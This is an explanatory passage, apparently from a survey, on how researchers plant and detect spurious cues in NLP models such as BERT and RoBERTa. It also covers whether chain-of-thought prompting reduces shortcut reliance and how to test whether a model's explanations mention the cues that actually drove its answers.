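A cue can also be a topic, which no single word captures. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023; not the group that planted "honestly") used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 4 and human labels for mentions of food, service and ambiance. To tie ambiance to positive sentiment, they deleted every training review that mentioned ambiance and scored below 3. The remaining reviews are all genuine, so a reader who saw only a few of them would notice nothing odd.

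To measure reliance on a topic, they compared accuracy on reviews that mention it with accuracy on reviews that don't, separately for each label. With two labels, the calculation is

Δ(label) = accuracy on reviews with that label that mention the topic − accuracy on reviews with that label that don't

bias = Δ(positive) − Δ(negative).

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on both positive and negative reviews that don't mention food. On reviews that do, it is 94% accurate if they are positive and 80% if they are negative. Accuracy is therefore 4 points higher on positive reviews that mention food and 10 points lower on negative ones, so the model's bias is 4 − (−10) = 14 points. If half of the food reviews are positive, its overall accuracy on them is 87%, just 3 points lower than on the others, because the gain on positive reviews offsets part of the loss on negative ones. With five labels, the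 measure averages the same difference over all pairs of labels.

DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had a bias of −0.9 points for ambiance after training on the full dataset and 7.0 points after training on the filtered one. Its accuracy on ambiance reviews with balanced labels fell from 75.7% to 66.0%. Filtering also shrinks the training set, which could lower accuracy by itself, but accuracy on the other reviews fell by only 3 points. Applying the same filter to food produced a bias of 14.9 points.

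Zhou and colleagues also masked the ten words most strongly associated with each topic, to check whether the model had learned only a few telltale words. They ran this check on unfiltered datasets, some of which were already biased. For instance, film reviews that mention music are mostly positive, and DistilBERT's bias for music was 12.1 points before masking and 8.3 after. The effect was much weaker when they put the correlation in a prompt with eight examples for GPT-3.5. For ambiance, the biased prompt produced slightly less bias than a balanced one.

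Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, made the restaurant data more extreme by keeping only reviews that mention ambiance and score 3 or 4, or that don't mention it and score 0, 1 or 2. They also listed each review's topics in the prompt, which made the cue easier to learn, and reversed the correlation in the test data. Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on these reviews, was less accurate on the reversed data than the same model fine-tuned without the correlation. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used the ambiance correlation as one of four faults that they deliberately trained into seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They excluded runs in which the training failed to produce the fault, so even deliberate training does not always make a model rely on a cue.

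### Finding cues that are already in the data

Planting a cue shows that a model can learn it, but not which cues a model has learned from an ordinary dataset. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, is a method for finding those cues without a list of candidates drawn up by people. They applied it to MultiNLI and to two models fine-tuned on that dataset, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which has a similar design but more pretraining.

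First, GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. The test for negation, for example, returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, including "no", "not", "never" and "don't". Because each cue is defined in code, the same line can later be used to count the cue's occurrences, check that an edit has removed it and sort the training data.

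GPT-4o produced 625 candidates. Removing duplicates left 395. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, then compared each line of code with its description and with its results on real examples, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty lines. This left 301 candidates. Merging those that had similar descriptions and picked out mostly the same examples left 172.

A statistical filter reduced the 172 cues to ten. For every combination of cue and label, it counts how often the two occur together and applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that an association that strong would arise by chance. Because 172 cues and three labels make 516 combinations, the filter corrects for the number of tests. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times higher when the cue is present, and the association must also hold in the 30% of the examples that Ravuru and Srivastava had set aside. The filter also drops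 cues found in more than 90% of a label's examples, since they may be part of what the label means. It then ranks the remaining cues by how strong, common and precise they are.

The first check on the models, rather than the data, looks for excess errors on bias-conflicting examples, as described earlier. Both models made such errors for all ten cues. But examples that share a cue may also share something else that causes the errors, so the last stage changes the cue itself.

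GPT-4o rewrites a pair of sentences to remove the cue while keeping the correct label the same. Its instructions forbid simply replacing the cue with a synonym. Code then checks that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being given the correct label. If the cue remains or Qwen3-32B's label is wrong, GPT-4o gets the feedback and tries again.

### The probability shift

For each pair of original and edited text, UNMASK measures how the model's probability changes for y, the label that the cue suggests:

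Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text).

In the example from the first section, the premise is "The hall was empty", the hypothesis is "Nobody was in the hall", and the cue suggests contradiction. Suppose a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.62. After the hypothesis changes to "The hall was unoccupied", the probability is 0.17. Then

Δp = 0.17 − 0.62 = −0.45.

Removing the word lowered the probability of contradiction by 45 percentage points and changed the predicted label.

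The predicted label doesn't have to change, however. Suppose that the premise is "The hall was full of dancers", so that contradiction is correct, and that the probability of contradiction falls from 0.97 to 0.88 when "Nobody was in the hall" becomes "The hall was deserted". Δp is −0.09, but a comparison of labels would miss this because the predicted label is the same. UNMASK edits examples of this second kind, in which the cue suggests the correct label.

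One such shift could be due to the particular wording, so UNMASK averages over many pairs and applies a paired t-test. With d for the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, and n for the number of pairs,

t = d × √n.

A model counts as using the cue if the average shift is below −3 points and the p-value is below 0.01.

### Which cues BERT and RoBERTa used

Ravuru and Srivastava trained each model three times and got the same verdicts each time. P stands for the premise and H for the hypothesis. The shifts shown are for BERT.

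| Cue | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Average shift (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Used | Used |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Used | Used |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all the different words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Used | Used |
| Negation in H | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Used | Used |
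| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Used | Used |
| H more than 1.5 times as long as P | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Used | Used |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in P, "no" or "none" in H | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Used | Not shown |
| "And", "but" or "however" in P, "never" or "always" in H | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Used | Not shown |
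| Absolute words in both, negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Used | Not shown |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in P, "never", "none" or "no" in H | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not shown | Not shown |

The test confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The nine cues overlap, because the first three are the same cue with different thresholds, and any pair with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis also matches the general negation cue. But the method did recover the word overlap and negation cues that earlier researchers had found by hand.

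The clearest evidence that a model need not rely on a correlation in its training data comes from the cue that combines "there" or a form of "to be" with "no" or "none". BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same data and tested with the same 78 edits. In the runs for which Ravuru and Srivastava report test statistics, t was −3.1 for BERT and −0.1 for RoBERTa. In the earlier check, RoBERTa's errors on bias-conflicting examples had suggested that it relied on this cue, but the edits did not reveal any reliance.

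When the cue with the highest odds ratio is present, 83% of pairs are contradictions, or odds of almost 5 to 1, compared with about 1 to 2 otherwise. Neither model met the standard for using this cue, but it is rare, appearing in only 1% of contradictions, and the test had only 27 pairs. BERT's average shift was −7.4 points, well past the 3-point threshold, but the p-value was 0.113.

The result for this cue is best read as undecided. Ravuru and Srivastava put the test's power at 0.34, meaning it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of this size. They still think BERT probably doesn't use the cue, because the effect is small. But d was 0.32, larger than the roughly 0.28 for negation in the hypothesis, which passed easily with 421 pairs. With the same d, this cue would have passed with about 70 pairs.

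### What makes a cue spurious

UNMASK gave a very different result for sentiment. The filter selected ten cues for SST-2 and ten for IMDB, a set of longer film reviews. Each cue was a group of words, such as "excellent" and "superb" or "stupid" and "terrible". The cues predicted the label about as well as the NLI cues did, with average odds ratios of about 5. Only 13 of the 20 occurred often enough to test, and BERT used none of them by UNMASK's standard. The average shift was −0.3 points on SST-2 and −0.7 on IMDB. These results come from one training run of one model.

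Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express what the label records, whereas word overlap is logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT may still use "terrible" despite this result. An acceptable edit has to leave the review as negative as before, so other words must still carry the sentiment, and BERT can use those instead. In another experiment, they erased information about these cues from BERT's internal representation, and accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%.

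Their explanation also fits poorly with their results on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not. Derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" express toxicity much as "terrible" expresses a low opinion. Yet removing them lowered the probability BERT assigned to "toxic" by 67 points, the largest shift of all, even though the edits were meant to leave the comments toxic. The test measures how much a model depends on particular wording, but we have to look at the task to judge whether it should.

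Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, answer that question with two probabilities. Both describe the correct label, not any model's prediction. For a feature and a label y,

- the probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if we replaced the feature in an example that has both the feature and label y;
- the probability of sufficiency is the chance that the correct label would become y if we put the feature into an example that has neither.

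A director's name in a film review scores low on both. Neither replacing "Spielberg" with another name nor adding "Spielberg" to a review changes the opinion expressed. The feature is irrelevant, so a good classifier should not react to it.

Negation is different because a word like "nobody" can be necessary for a contradiction without being sufficient for one. If the premise says the hall is full of dancers, "Nobody was in the hall" is a contradiction, and replacing "nobody" with "somebody" makes it an entailment. If the premise says the hall is empty, "Somebody was in the hall" is the contradiction, and replacing "somebody" with "nobody" makes it an entailment. A good classifier therefore has to use both the word and the premise, and it is at fault only if it predicts the label from the word alone.

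Joshi and colleagues put word overlap in the same category. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor." Replacing "actor" in the hypothesis with "teacher", "paid" with "liked", or "doctor" with "guard" breaks the entailment. Most replacements would change the label in this way, because only a near-synonym would preserve it.

They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, and admit that this makes nearly every feature in language somewhat spurious, since context can override almost any of them. Gardner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning, counting every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts their view with the older causal view, which calls a correlation spurious if no direct causal link explains it. On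 the causal view, "Spielberg" is spurious and "not" isn't, although crowd workers' habits can make the link between "not" and contradiction stronger than it should be.

The two kinds of feature also differ inside a trained model. Joshi and colleagues planted an irrelevant cue in MultiNLI by adding "!!" to the end of some hypotheses, 90% of them neutral, and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the data. They then measured how easily a simple probe could detect the cue in the model's internal representation. The score was 47.6, where higher means easier to detect. It fell to 10.2 when they balanced the training data so that "!!" no longer predicted a label. For word overlap, the same treatment left the score almost unchanged (3.5 and 3.6). Once the correlation is gone, "!!" doesn't help a model predict the label, but the model still has to compare the words of the two sentences. However, two other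 methods of weakening the correlation did little to make "!!" harder to detect.

The right test depends on the kind of cue. If the cue is irrelevant to the label, it is enough to swap it and check whether the prediction stays the same. Deleting "not" doesn't test for a shortcut, because the prediction should change. One alternative is to keep the cue and change the rest of the example until another label is correct. McCoy and colleagues did this with HANS, in which every hypothesis consists of words from the premise.

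This alternative also has a weakness, because the other things that change may be difficult in themselves. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with examples from MultiNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, using only examples where entailment is the wrong label. BERT scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on MultiNLI, and RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% and 93.6%. HANS contains passives and sentences that begin with "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI, so some of its difficulty may come from the grammar. How much a model appears to rely on word overlap therefore depends heavily on the test set.

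### What else an edit changes

UNMASK avoids the problem with deletion by removing the cue word but keeping its meaning. However, other words then have to express that meaning, so any edit of this kind changes more than the cue.

Ravuru and Srivastava illustrate this with a pair about temples in Nepal. The premise is that Hindu and Buddhist temples may both take the pagoda form, and it also describes "all" the temples of two other styles. The hypothesis is that "neither" kind may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows how to build it. The edit deletes "all" twice and rewrites the hypothesis so that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown".

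The edit removes four of the ten cues at once, and the resulting shift counts towards each of them. Ravuru and Srivastava accept that their figures are therefore upper bounds on what any one cue contributes. On CivilComments, for example, edits that removed interjections together with any other cues in the comment lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but edits that removed only the interjections had no significant effect (p = 0.068).

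The new hypothesis also still contains a negation, "cannot". The code reports that the cue is gone because its list of 21 words includes "can't" but not "cannot". (The list also lacks "nobody", so the code would miss the example of the empty hall.) If a model treats "cannot" much like "not", such an edit will understate the model's reliance on negation.

Other side effects make a model seem to rely on a cue more than it does. A human reviewer checked 50 of the NLI edits and found that five did not strictly preserve the label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If one edit in ten really turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect classifier would show an average shift of −10 points without relying on any cue, which is beyond the threshold of −3. This is a worst case, because the five failures were borderline and the reviewer thought a lenient judge would accept them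 all.

The original sentences also came from MultiNLI's training data, so BERT and RoBERTa had already seen them with their correct labels but had not seen the edited versions. A model may be less confident about any new wording. For one cue, the same edits changed BERT's output but not RoBERTa's, which neither the new wording nor the changed labels can easily explain. For the other cues, one could compare each edit with an equally extensive rewording that keeps the cue. If both lowered the probability by the same amount, removing the cue would not be the reason for the drop.

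This method doesn't work for some cues. A line of code can look for "not" or count shared words, but Ravuru and Srivastava note that it can't capture a topic or a style. Salience methods, which a later section covers, score the influence of individual words and don't require defining the cue in code. For a cue like ambiance, which people can express in many ways, planting the cue is the more dependable test.

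## Whether step-by-step prompting reduces shortcut use

BERT and RoBERTa output only a label, so researchers have to edit the input to find out which cues they use. A large language model can also write out its reasoning, but asking for reasoning may change which cues it relies on, in which case the reasoning would describe the changed behaviour and not how the model classifies text without the request.

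Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, compared models' answers with and without chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting on a collection of test sets called Shortcut Suite. They concluded that CoT prompting "notably reduces shortcut reliance", but their results only partly support this conclusion. The models they tested are now several generations old.

### The Shortcut Suite test sets

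The standard set has 3,000 MultiNLI examples, with equal numbers of each label. Of the six other test sets, three come from HANS and three alter the standard set in ways that should not change the correct labels.

| Test set | Possible cue | How Yuan and colleagues built it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The hypothesis uses only words from the premise | 3,000 HANS examples, half of them entailment |
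| Subsequence | The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The same |
| Constituent | The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | The same |
| Negation | A strong negation word | Add a truism such as "and green is not red" to the end of the hypothesis |
| Position | Where the relevant words stand | Add a phrase such as "and red is red" five times at the start or end of the premise or hypothesis |
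| Style | Archaic wording | Rewrite the premise in the style of the Bible with a style-transfer model |

The added phrases are always true, so joining them to a sentence doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. The style-transfer model used for the Bible set, however, may change a sentence's meaning.

Yuan and colleagues tested eight models with four prompts. One prompt asked for a label with no examples, and another added three labelled examples from MultiNLI. The other two were CoT versions of these, in which the model had to write an analysis before its label. GPT-4 wrote the sample analyses for the version with examples.

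### Accuracy with and without reasoning

The bias-conflicting examples in HANS are those whose correct label is not entailment. The table gives percent accuracy on them, first for direct answers and then for CoT, both with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.8 → 77.3 | 58.3 → 59.3 | 40.2 → 35.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 73.5 → 61.3 | 80.0 → 94.0 |
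| Gemini-Pro | 97.7 → 94.6 | 48.6 → 56.3 | 47.2 → 58.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40.0 → 46.0 | 46.4 → 42.1 | 25.4 → 34.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 42.2 → 74.6 | 6.0 → 56.8 | 0.8 → 41.7 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 40.7 → 69.7 | 53.8 → 44.7 | 34.9 → 25.3 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 41.7 → 32.0 | 25.5 → 24.8 | 14.6 → 28.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.2 → 94.7 | 73.9 → 63.5 | 75.9 → 58.4 |

Accuracy rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The average gain was 5.3 points, but only 0.1 points when LLaMA2-13B is excluded.

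CoT made LLaMA2-13B less biased towards entailment on the constituent examples, but no better at telling entailed examples from the others. When it answered directly, it labelled almost every example as entailment, so it got 95.9% of the entailed ones right and 0.8% of the others. With CoT, the figures were 53.9% and 41.7%, and its accuracy on the whole set went from 48.4% to 47.8%. Yuan and colleagues found that the model also leaned towards entailment on the standard set, so part of the bias that CoT reduced may have been a general preference for that label rather than a response to overlapping words.

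GPT-4's gain on the constituent set is more convincing because its accuracy on the entailed examples barely changed (96.7% to 96.0%). On the subsequence set, however, GPT-4 got 2.2 points better on the entailed examples and 12.2 points worse on the non-entailed ones, as we would expect if reasoning had made it rely more on the overlap.

The later LLaMA3 models, which Yuan and colleagues cover in an appendix, show the same trade-off. In all six comparisons, CoT raised accuracy on the bias-conflicting examples and lowered it on the entailed ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model on the constituent set, accuracy rose from 11.1% to 71.6% on the bias-conflicting examples and fell from 83.9% to 48.5% on the entailed ones.

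CoT looks better on the sets with added phrases. It raised accuracy for seven of the eight main models on negation and six on position, though only four on style. But CoT also raised six models' accuracy on the standard set, so the better measure is how far accuracy drops from the standard set when the cue is added. For GPT-4, the added negation lowered accuracy by 31.3 points when the model answered directly and by 23.0 with CoT. For Gemini-Pro, CoT reduced the drop from 23.1 points to 7.5. For Mistral-7B, the drop grew from 11.3 points to 23.3 with CoT, even though accuracy on the negation set itself improved from 38.1% to 46.3%.

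These performance drops may not all be due to shortcuts, since a phrase like "and green is not red" might also confuse a model. A model that uses negation as a shortcut should specifically choose the contradiction label more often. Yuan and colleagues saw this increase for GPT-4 and LLaMA2-13B.

The best support for their conclusion comes from prompts with examples. Given three ordinary MultiNLI examples, LLaMA2-70B labeled nearly everything in the HANS sets as entailment, and its accuracy on the bias-conflicting examples fell to between 1.6% and 3.6%. When the examples came with written analyses, its accuracy reached 66.2% on lexical overlap, 54.0% on subsequences and 38.4% on constituents. Across all eight models, adding analyses to the examples raised accuracy in 16 of the 24 comparisons. Much of this gain recovered accuracy that the models had lost when given the examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo's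 accuracy on lexical overlap fell from 83.8% to 38.7% with MultiNLI examples, but rose to 90.3% when the examples came from the overlap set instead.

### Two scores for the explanations

Yuan and colleagues also scored the written analyses. Their semantic fidelity score uses BERT to turn the prompt and the response into lists of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. For their internal consistency score, an NLI model estimates the probability that one step of the analysis contradicts another, with the final answer counting as the last step. An analysis scores 0 if this probability exceeds one third for any pair of steps, and 1 otherwise. The explanation quality score is the average of the two:

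quality = 0.5 × semantic fidelity + 0.5 × internal consistency.

A response can score well on semantic fidelity by repeating the prompt, so the metric doesn't measure faithfulness, despite its name. Most models scored above 85%. An invented justification can be as consistent as a true account, because consistency depends only on the text.

The consistency score isn't a reliable measure of consistency either. GPT-4 labelled all the bias-conflicting examples of lexical overlap correctly, yet only 11.3% of its analyses counted as consistent, compared with 35.3% on the entailed examples. All eight models had lower consistency scores on the bias-conflicting examples. This is probably because a good analysis has to restate both sentences. If the premise is that the actor paid the doctor and the hypothesis is that the doctor paid the actor, the NLI model may flag the two restatements as a contradiction.

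Long analyses also have more chances to fail. Five steps make ten pairs, and if the NLI model randomly flagged 10% of consistent pairs, only about 35% of consistent five-step analyses would pass.

### Errors that a reader can see

The analyses are more informative than the scores. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that the hypothesis "simply restates the same idea" and that the two sentences were "syntactically identical". It therefore concluded that the premise entails the hypothesis.

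A reader can see the mistake at once, because the sentences are not identical and different people do the recommending. This makes the analysis more useful than a label alone, which would show only that the answer was wrong. The false statement in the analysis is about these two sentences. The researchers interpreted it to mean that Gemini-Pro treats any unbroken run of words from the premise as entailed, but the analysis does not state that general rule.

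A model that misread the grammar and thought the professor had recommended the bankers could have produced the same analysis. One could separate the two explanations by changing the hypothesis to "The bankers had the professor's recommendation", which keeps the meaning but breaks the matching run of words. A model that had matched the words should then be less likely to answer entailment, while one that had misread the premise should repeat its mistake. Yuan and colleagues did not report such an edit.

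The researchers sorted the errors into three types. In distraction, irrelevant text leads the model to overlook the relevant part. One premise repeated "red is red" several times and ended with "Look, there's a legend here", and the hypothesis was that there was a well-known hero here. The model described the premise as a series of repetitions, found no connection with the hypothesis and answered neutral. It came close to mentioning the cue, because it gave the repetition as part of its reason. Seven of the eight models were least accurate when the repeated phrases stood at the start of one of the sentences.

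Yuan and colleagues call the next type disguised comprehension, in which the model swaps one idea for another that looks similar. One model restated "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" as "some doctors believed that the managers introduced the bankers". Moving "that" changed the meaning, so that the managers introduced the bankers instead of the doctors doing so. The model then made a second mistake when it went from reasoning that the managers might have introduced the bankers to concluding that they had.

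The last type is logical fallacy. From "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor", a model inferred that the judge knew the lawyer. Its analysis listed this claim as a fact in the premise, then used it to support the same conclusion.

In the last two cases, the hypothesis is again an unbroken run of words from the premise, but neither analysis mentions this. A reader of only these two analyses might blame one error on poor grammar and the other on poor logic, and miss the cue they share. The models' stated confidence gave no warning either. It rarely fell below 60%, and it exceeded their accuracy by more on the shortcut sets than on the standard set.

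### Newer models

Prompted models now do much better on HANS than fine-tuned BERT, which got only about 52% right overall in Ravuru and Srivastava's runs. But Gemma 3 1B, a very small model with a billion parameters, still scored only 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested five larger models with eight SNLI examples in the prompt. The examples came with labels only, with an explanation of the correct label, or with an explanation for each possible label. When the examples included explanations, the model wrote similar ones before choosing a label. The table shows overall accuracy on HANS in percent.

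| Model | Labels only | Correct label explained | Every label explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 86.4 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9 | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1 | 78.3 | 85.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.0 | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 74.7 | 78.5 | 81.7 |

Explaining every label helped all five, though the two strongest gained less than 2 points. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its accuracy on ANLI by 4 to 5 points in each round. But ANLI tests many weaknesses at once, so this doesn't show that the model stopped using any particular cue.

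The explanations also lowered accuracy on SNLI, where the usual artifacts point to the right label. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 89.8% to 82.7% when it had to explain every label, while GPT-4o lost less than a point. Honda and Oka think that models can do well on SNLI by following the patterns in the examples, and that the explanations make models rely less on those patterns. A model that stopped using a shortcut would lose some accuracy on data where the shortcut works, but so would a model that had become worse at the task.

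Overall accuracy on HANS can also rise for the wrong reason. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) gave GPT-4o diagrams of each sentence's meaning. Its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, while its MultiNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences and made the model less likely to answer "entailment", which helps on HANS.

A gain in accuracy may even come from the format of the answers. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) reports that CoT raised Nemotron's accuracy by 43.8 points on a contract NLI test, largely because the scoring program often couldn't parse the model's direct answers. Two models that already did well gained nothing, and Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B got worse.

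#### Reasoning models

The closest evidence for reasoning models comes from other tests in which a tempting answer conflicts with the right one. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* found that Grok 4.7 still benefited from cues in the hypothesis despite its reasoning.

*DERELAB* (2026) measured confirmation bias as the gap between how often models update correctly when new information agrees with their earlier view and how often they do when it conflicts. On reasoning about rules that have exceptions, the bias nearly disappeared when Qwen3-32B used extended reasoning. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap on the same task, 93.5 percentage points, so a newer and stronger model is not necessarily less biased.

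*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with similar models that don't reason, using 30 items on human cognitive biases. The reasoning models were no less biased in any family. Their average bias score was 0.031 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so the direction of the difference is uncertain.

Longer reasoning can also lead a model towards a misleading cue. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73, but some models relied more on sleep and stress as their reasoning grew longer, and their predictions got worse, while DeepSeek R1's predictions improved. Numerical prediction is a different task from NLI, but the mixed results resemble those from Shortcut Suite.

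### What reasoning can reveal about direct answers

GPT-4 got 20% of the bias-conflicting constituent examples wrong when it answered directly and 6% wrong when it reasoned first. So on at least 14 of every 100 examples, its direct answer was wrong and its CoT answer was right. The analyses of those examples support the CoT answer and can't explain why the direct answer was wrong. Someone who read only the analyses would underestimate how often GPT-4 makes this mistake when it answers directly.

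On the subsequence set, by contrast, GPT-4 had a higher error rate with CoT (38.7%) than when it answered directly (26.5%). In at least 12 of every 100 cases, then, the CoT analysis led to a wrong answer where the direct answer was right. Some of these differences could be chance variation between runs, but chance alone is unlikely to move accuracy so far in opposite directions on two sets.

In the notation of the first section, the label comes from p(y | x, d) when the prompt asks only for the label (d), and from p(y | x, t, c) when the prompt asks for reasoning (c). The model's weights are the same in both cases, but the text it conditions on differs, so a cue may not have the same influence.

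*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a systematic difference of this kind by switching models' reasoning on and off. The test sentences included "Some boys play", which people usually take to mean that not all boys play, although strictly it would still be true if they all did. With reasoning on, 30 of 40 open models moved towards the strict reading of "some", "or" or both, while four moved the other way. GPT-5 also moved towards the strict reading when it reasoned at high rather than minimal effort. Neither reading is a mistake, so reasoning changed which inferences the models accept, not just their accuracy.

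They also cut reasoning traces short and made the model answer at that point. With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B inferred "not all" from "some" in 35.8% of cases. The figure rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. A finished trace that argues for the strict reading therefore doesn't show how the model would have answered without reasoning or partway through.

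#### When a direct answer isn't direct

Comparing step-by-step prompting with direct answers works only if the model answers directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop models from reasoning before the direct answer. They then asked 29 open models for only the final answer. On three benchmarks, the models wrote more than 16 tokens in 32% to 43% of cases, and roughly half to two thirds of these long answers contained a reasoning step.

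To get a direct answer, they started the model's reply with the opening of the answer and let the model generate at most 16 more tokens. This made a large difference for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model they ran with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, CoT improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked to be brief, but by 16.0 points over the forced answers.

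The problem is probably smaller in text classification. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found that models told not to reason sometimes did so anyway, least often on yes-or-no questions, more often on multiple-choice questions and most often on open ones. NLI, with its three fixed labels, is closest to multiple choice. But if any of the direct answers in Shortcut Suite included reasoning, the comparison would understate how much CoT helped or hurt.

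#### Testing the run that produced the reasoning

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model relies on the word "nobody" and whether it admits this. As in the earlier invented example, rewording the hypothesis without "nobody" lowers the probability of contradiction from 0.62 to 0.17 when the model answers directly. The tester then asks for reasoning, and the model gives a sound argument for entailment that doesn't cite "nobody" as a reason. These results don't establish that the model is concealing its reliance on the word, because the tester measured that reliance in direct answers and the model may not rely on the word when it reasons step by step.

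But suppose the tester also repeats the edit with CoT, sampling many analyses for each version, and the model answers contradiction 4% of the time with "nobody" and 3% without it. The word then makes almost no difference when the model reasons, so the analysis can accurately omit it. The model's direct answers do rely on the word, but the analysis isn't meant to explain those answers.

Showing that a model used a cue without mentioning it requires testing whether the model relies on that cue under the same prompt that produced the reasoning. Claims about direct answers need a test on direct answers, even if the reasoning seems to disclose the cues the model used. This distinction matters most for someone who runs a classifier without reasoning to save money and uses CoT only to audit it. Ariel and colleagues note that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three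 leading developers. The distinction matters less for these models because their traces and labels normally come from the same run.

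## Measuring whether an explanation mentions the cue

After researchers use an edit to show that a word changes a model's answer, they still need to check whether the explanation mentions the word. People can check a few dozen explanations by hand, but comparing models requires thousands, so researchers use automatic scores. Many of these scores build on a simple test with inserted words.

### The counterfactual test

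*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the counterfactual test. A program inserts a word or short phrase into an example and runs the model again. If the label changes and the new explanation contains none of the inserted words, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered neutral. Adding "blue" before "suit" changed its answer to contradiction, which is correct because the suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which is false and doesn't mention "blue".

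The models were versions of T5-base, a small language model, fine-tuned on human-written explanations. Besides e-SNLI, the researchers used CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, and ComVE, in which the task is to pick the sentence that violates common sense.

They searched for insertions in two ways. The random baseline put a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. The editor, a second T5-base model trained to fill gaps in a text to fit a given label, inserted text meant to produce a different label. Each method tried four insertions at each of four positions. The table shows the e-SNLI results for the model version with the highest total.

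| Insertions | Label changed | Inserted text missing from the explanation, when the label changed | Both, as a share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.2% | 57.8% | 20.4% |
| Editor | 60.0% | 45.7% | 27.4% |
| Either | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |

The last column, total unfaithfulness, is the product of the other two. The highest totals were 37% on e-SNLI, 52% on ComVE and 59% on CoS-E. Other versions of the model had lower totals, down to 31% on e-SNLI. The editor changed more labels than random words did, but the explanations left out random words more often, perhaps because such words were rare in the training data.

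These percentages, 37% to 59%, are the share of examples for which the search found an insertion that changes the label and goes unmentioned, so a longer search would probably find more. They are not the share of the models' ordinary explanations that are unfaithful, and Atanasova and colleagues also warn against reading them as an overall rate. An inserted word might change the label indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input, but they argue that the explanation should point to the insertion even then.

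The models were also trained on human explanations of why a label was correct, so they learned to write what a person would say about the example, regardless of what produced their own label. The results are therefore weak evidence about larger models that are prompted to explain their answers.

### Explanations that repeat the input

An explanation that copies out the whole input always passes the counterfactual test, because it contains the inserted word. But as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, it gives no information about which words mattered. A useful explanation has to mention the influential words and leave out the others.

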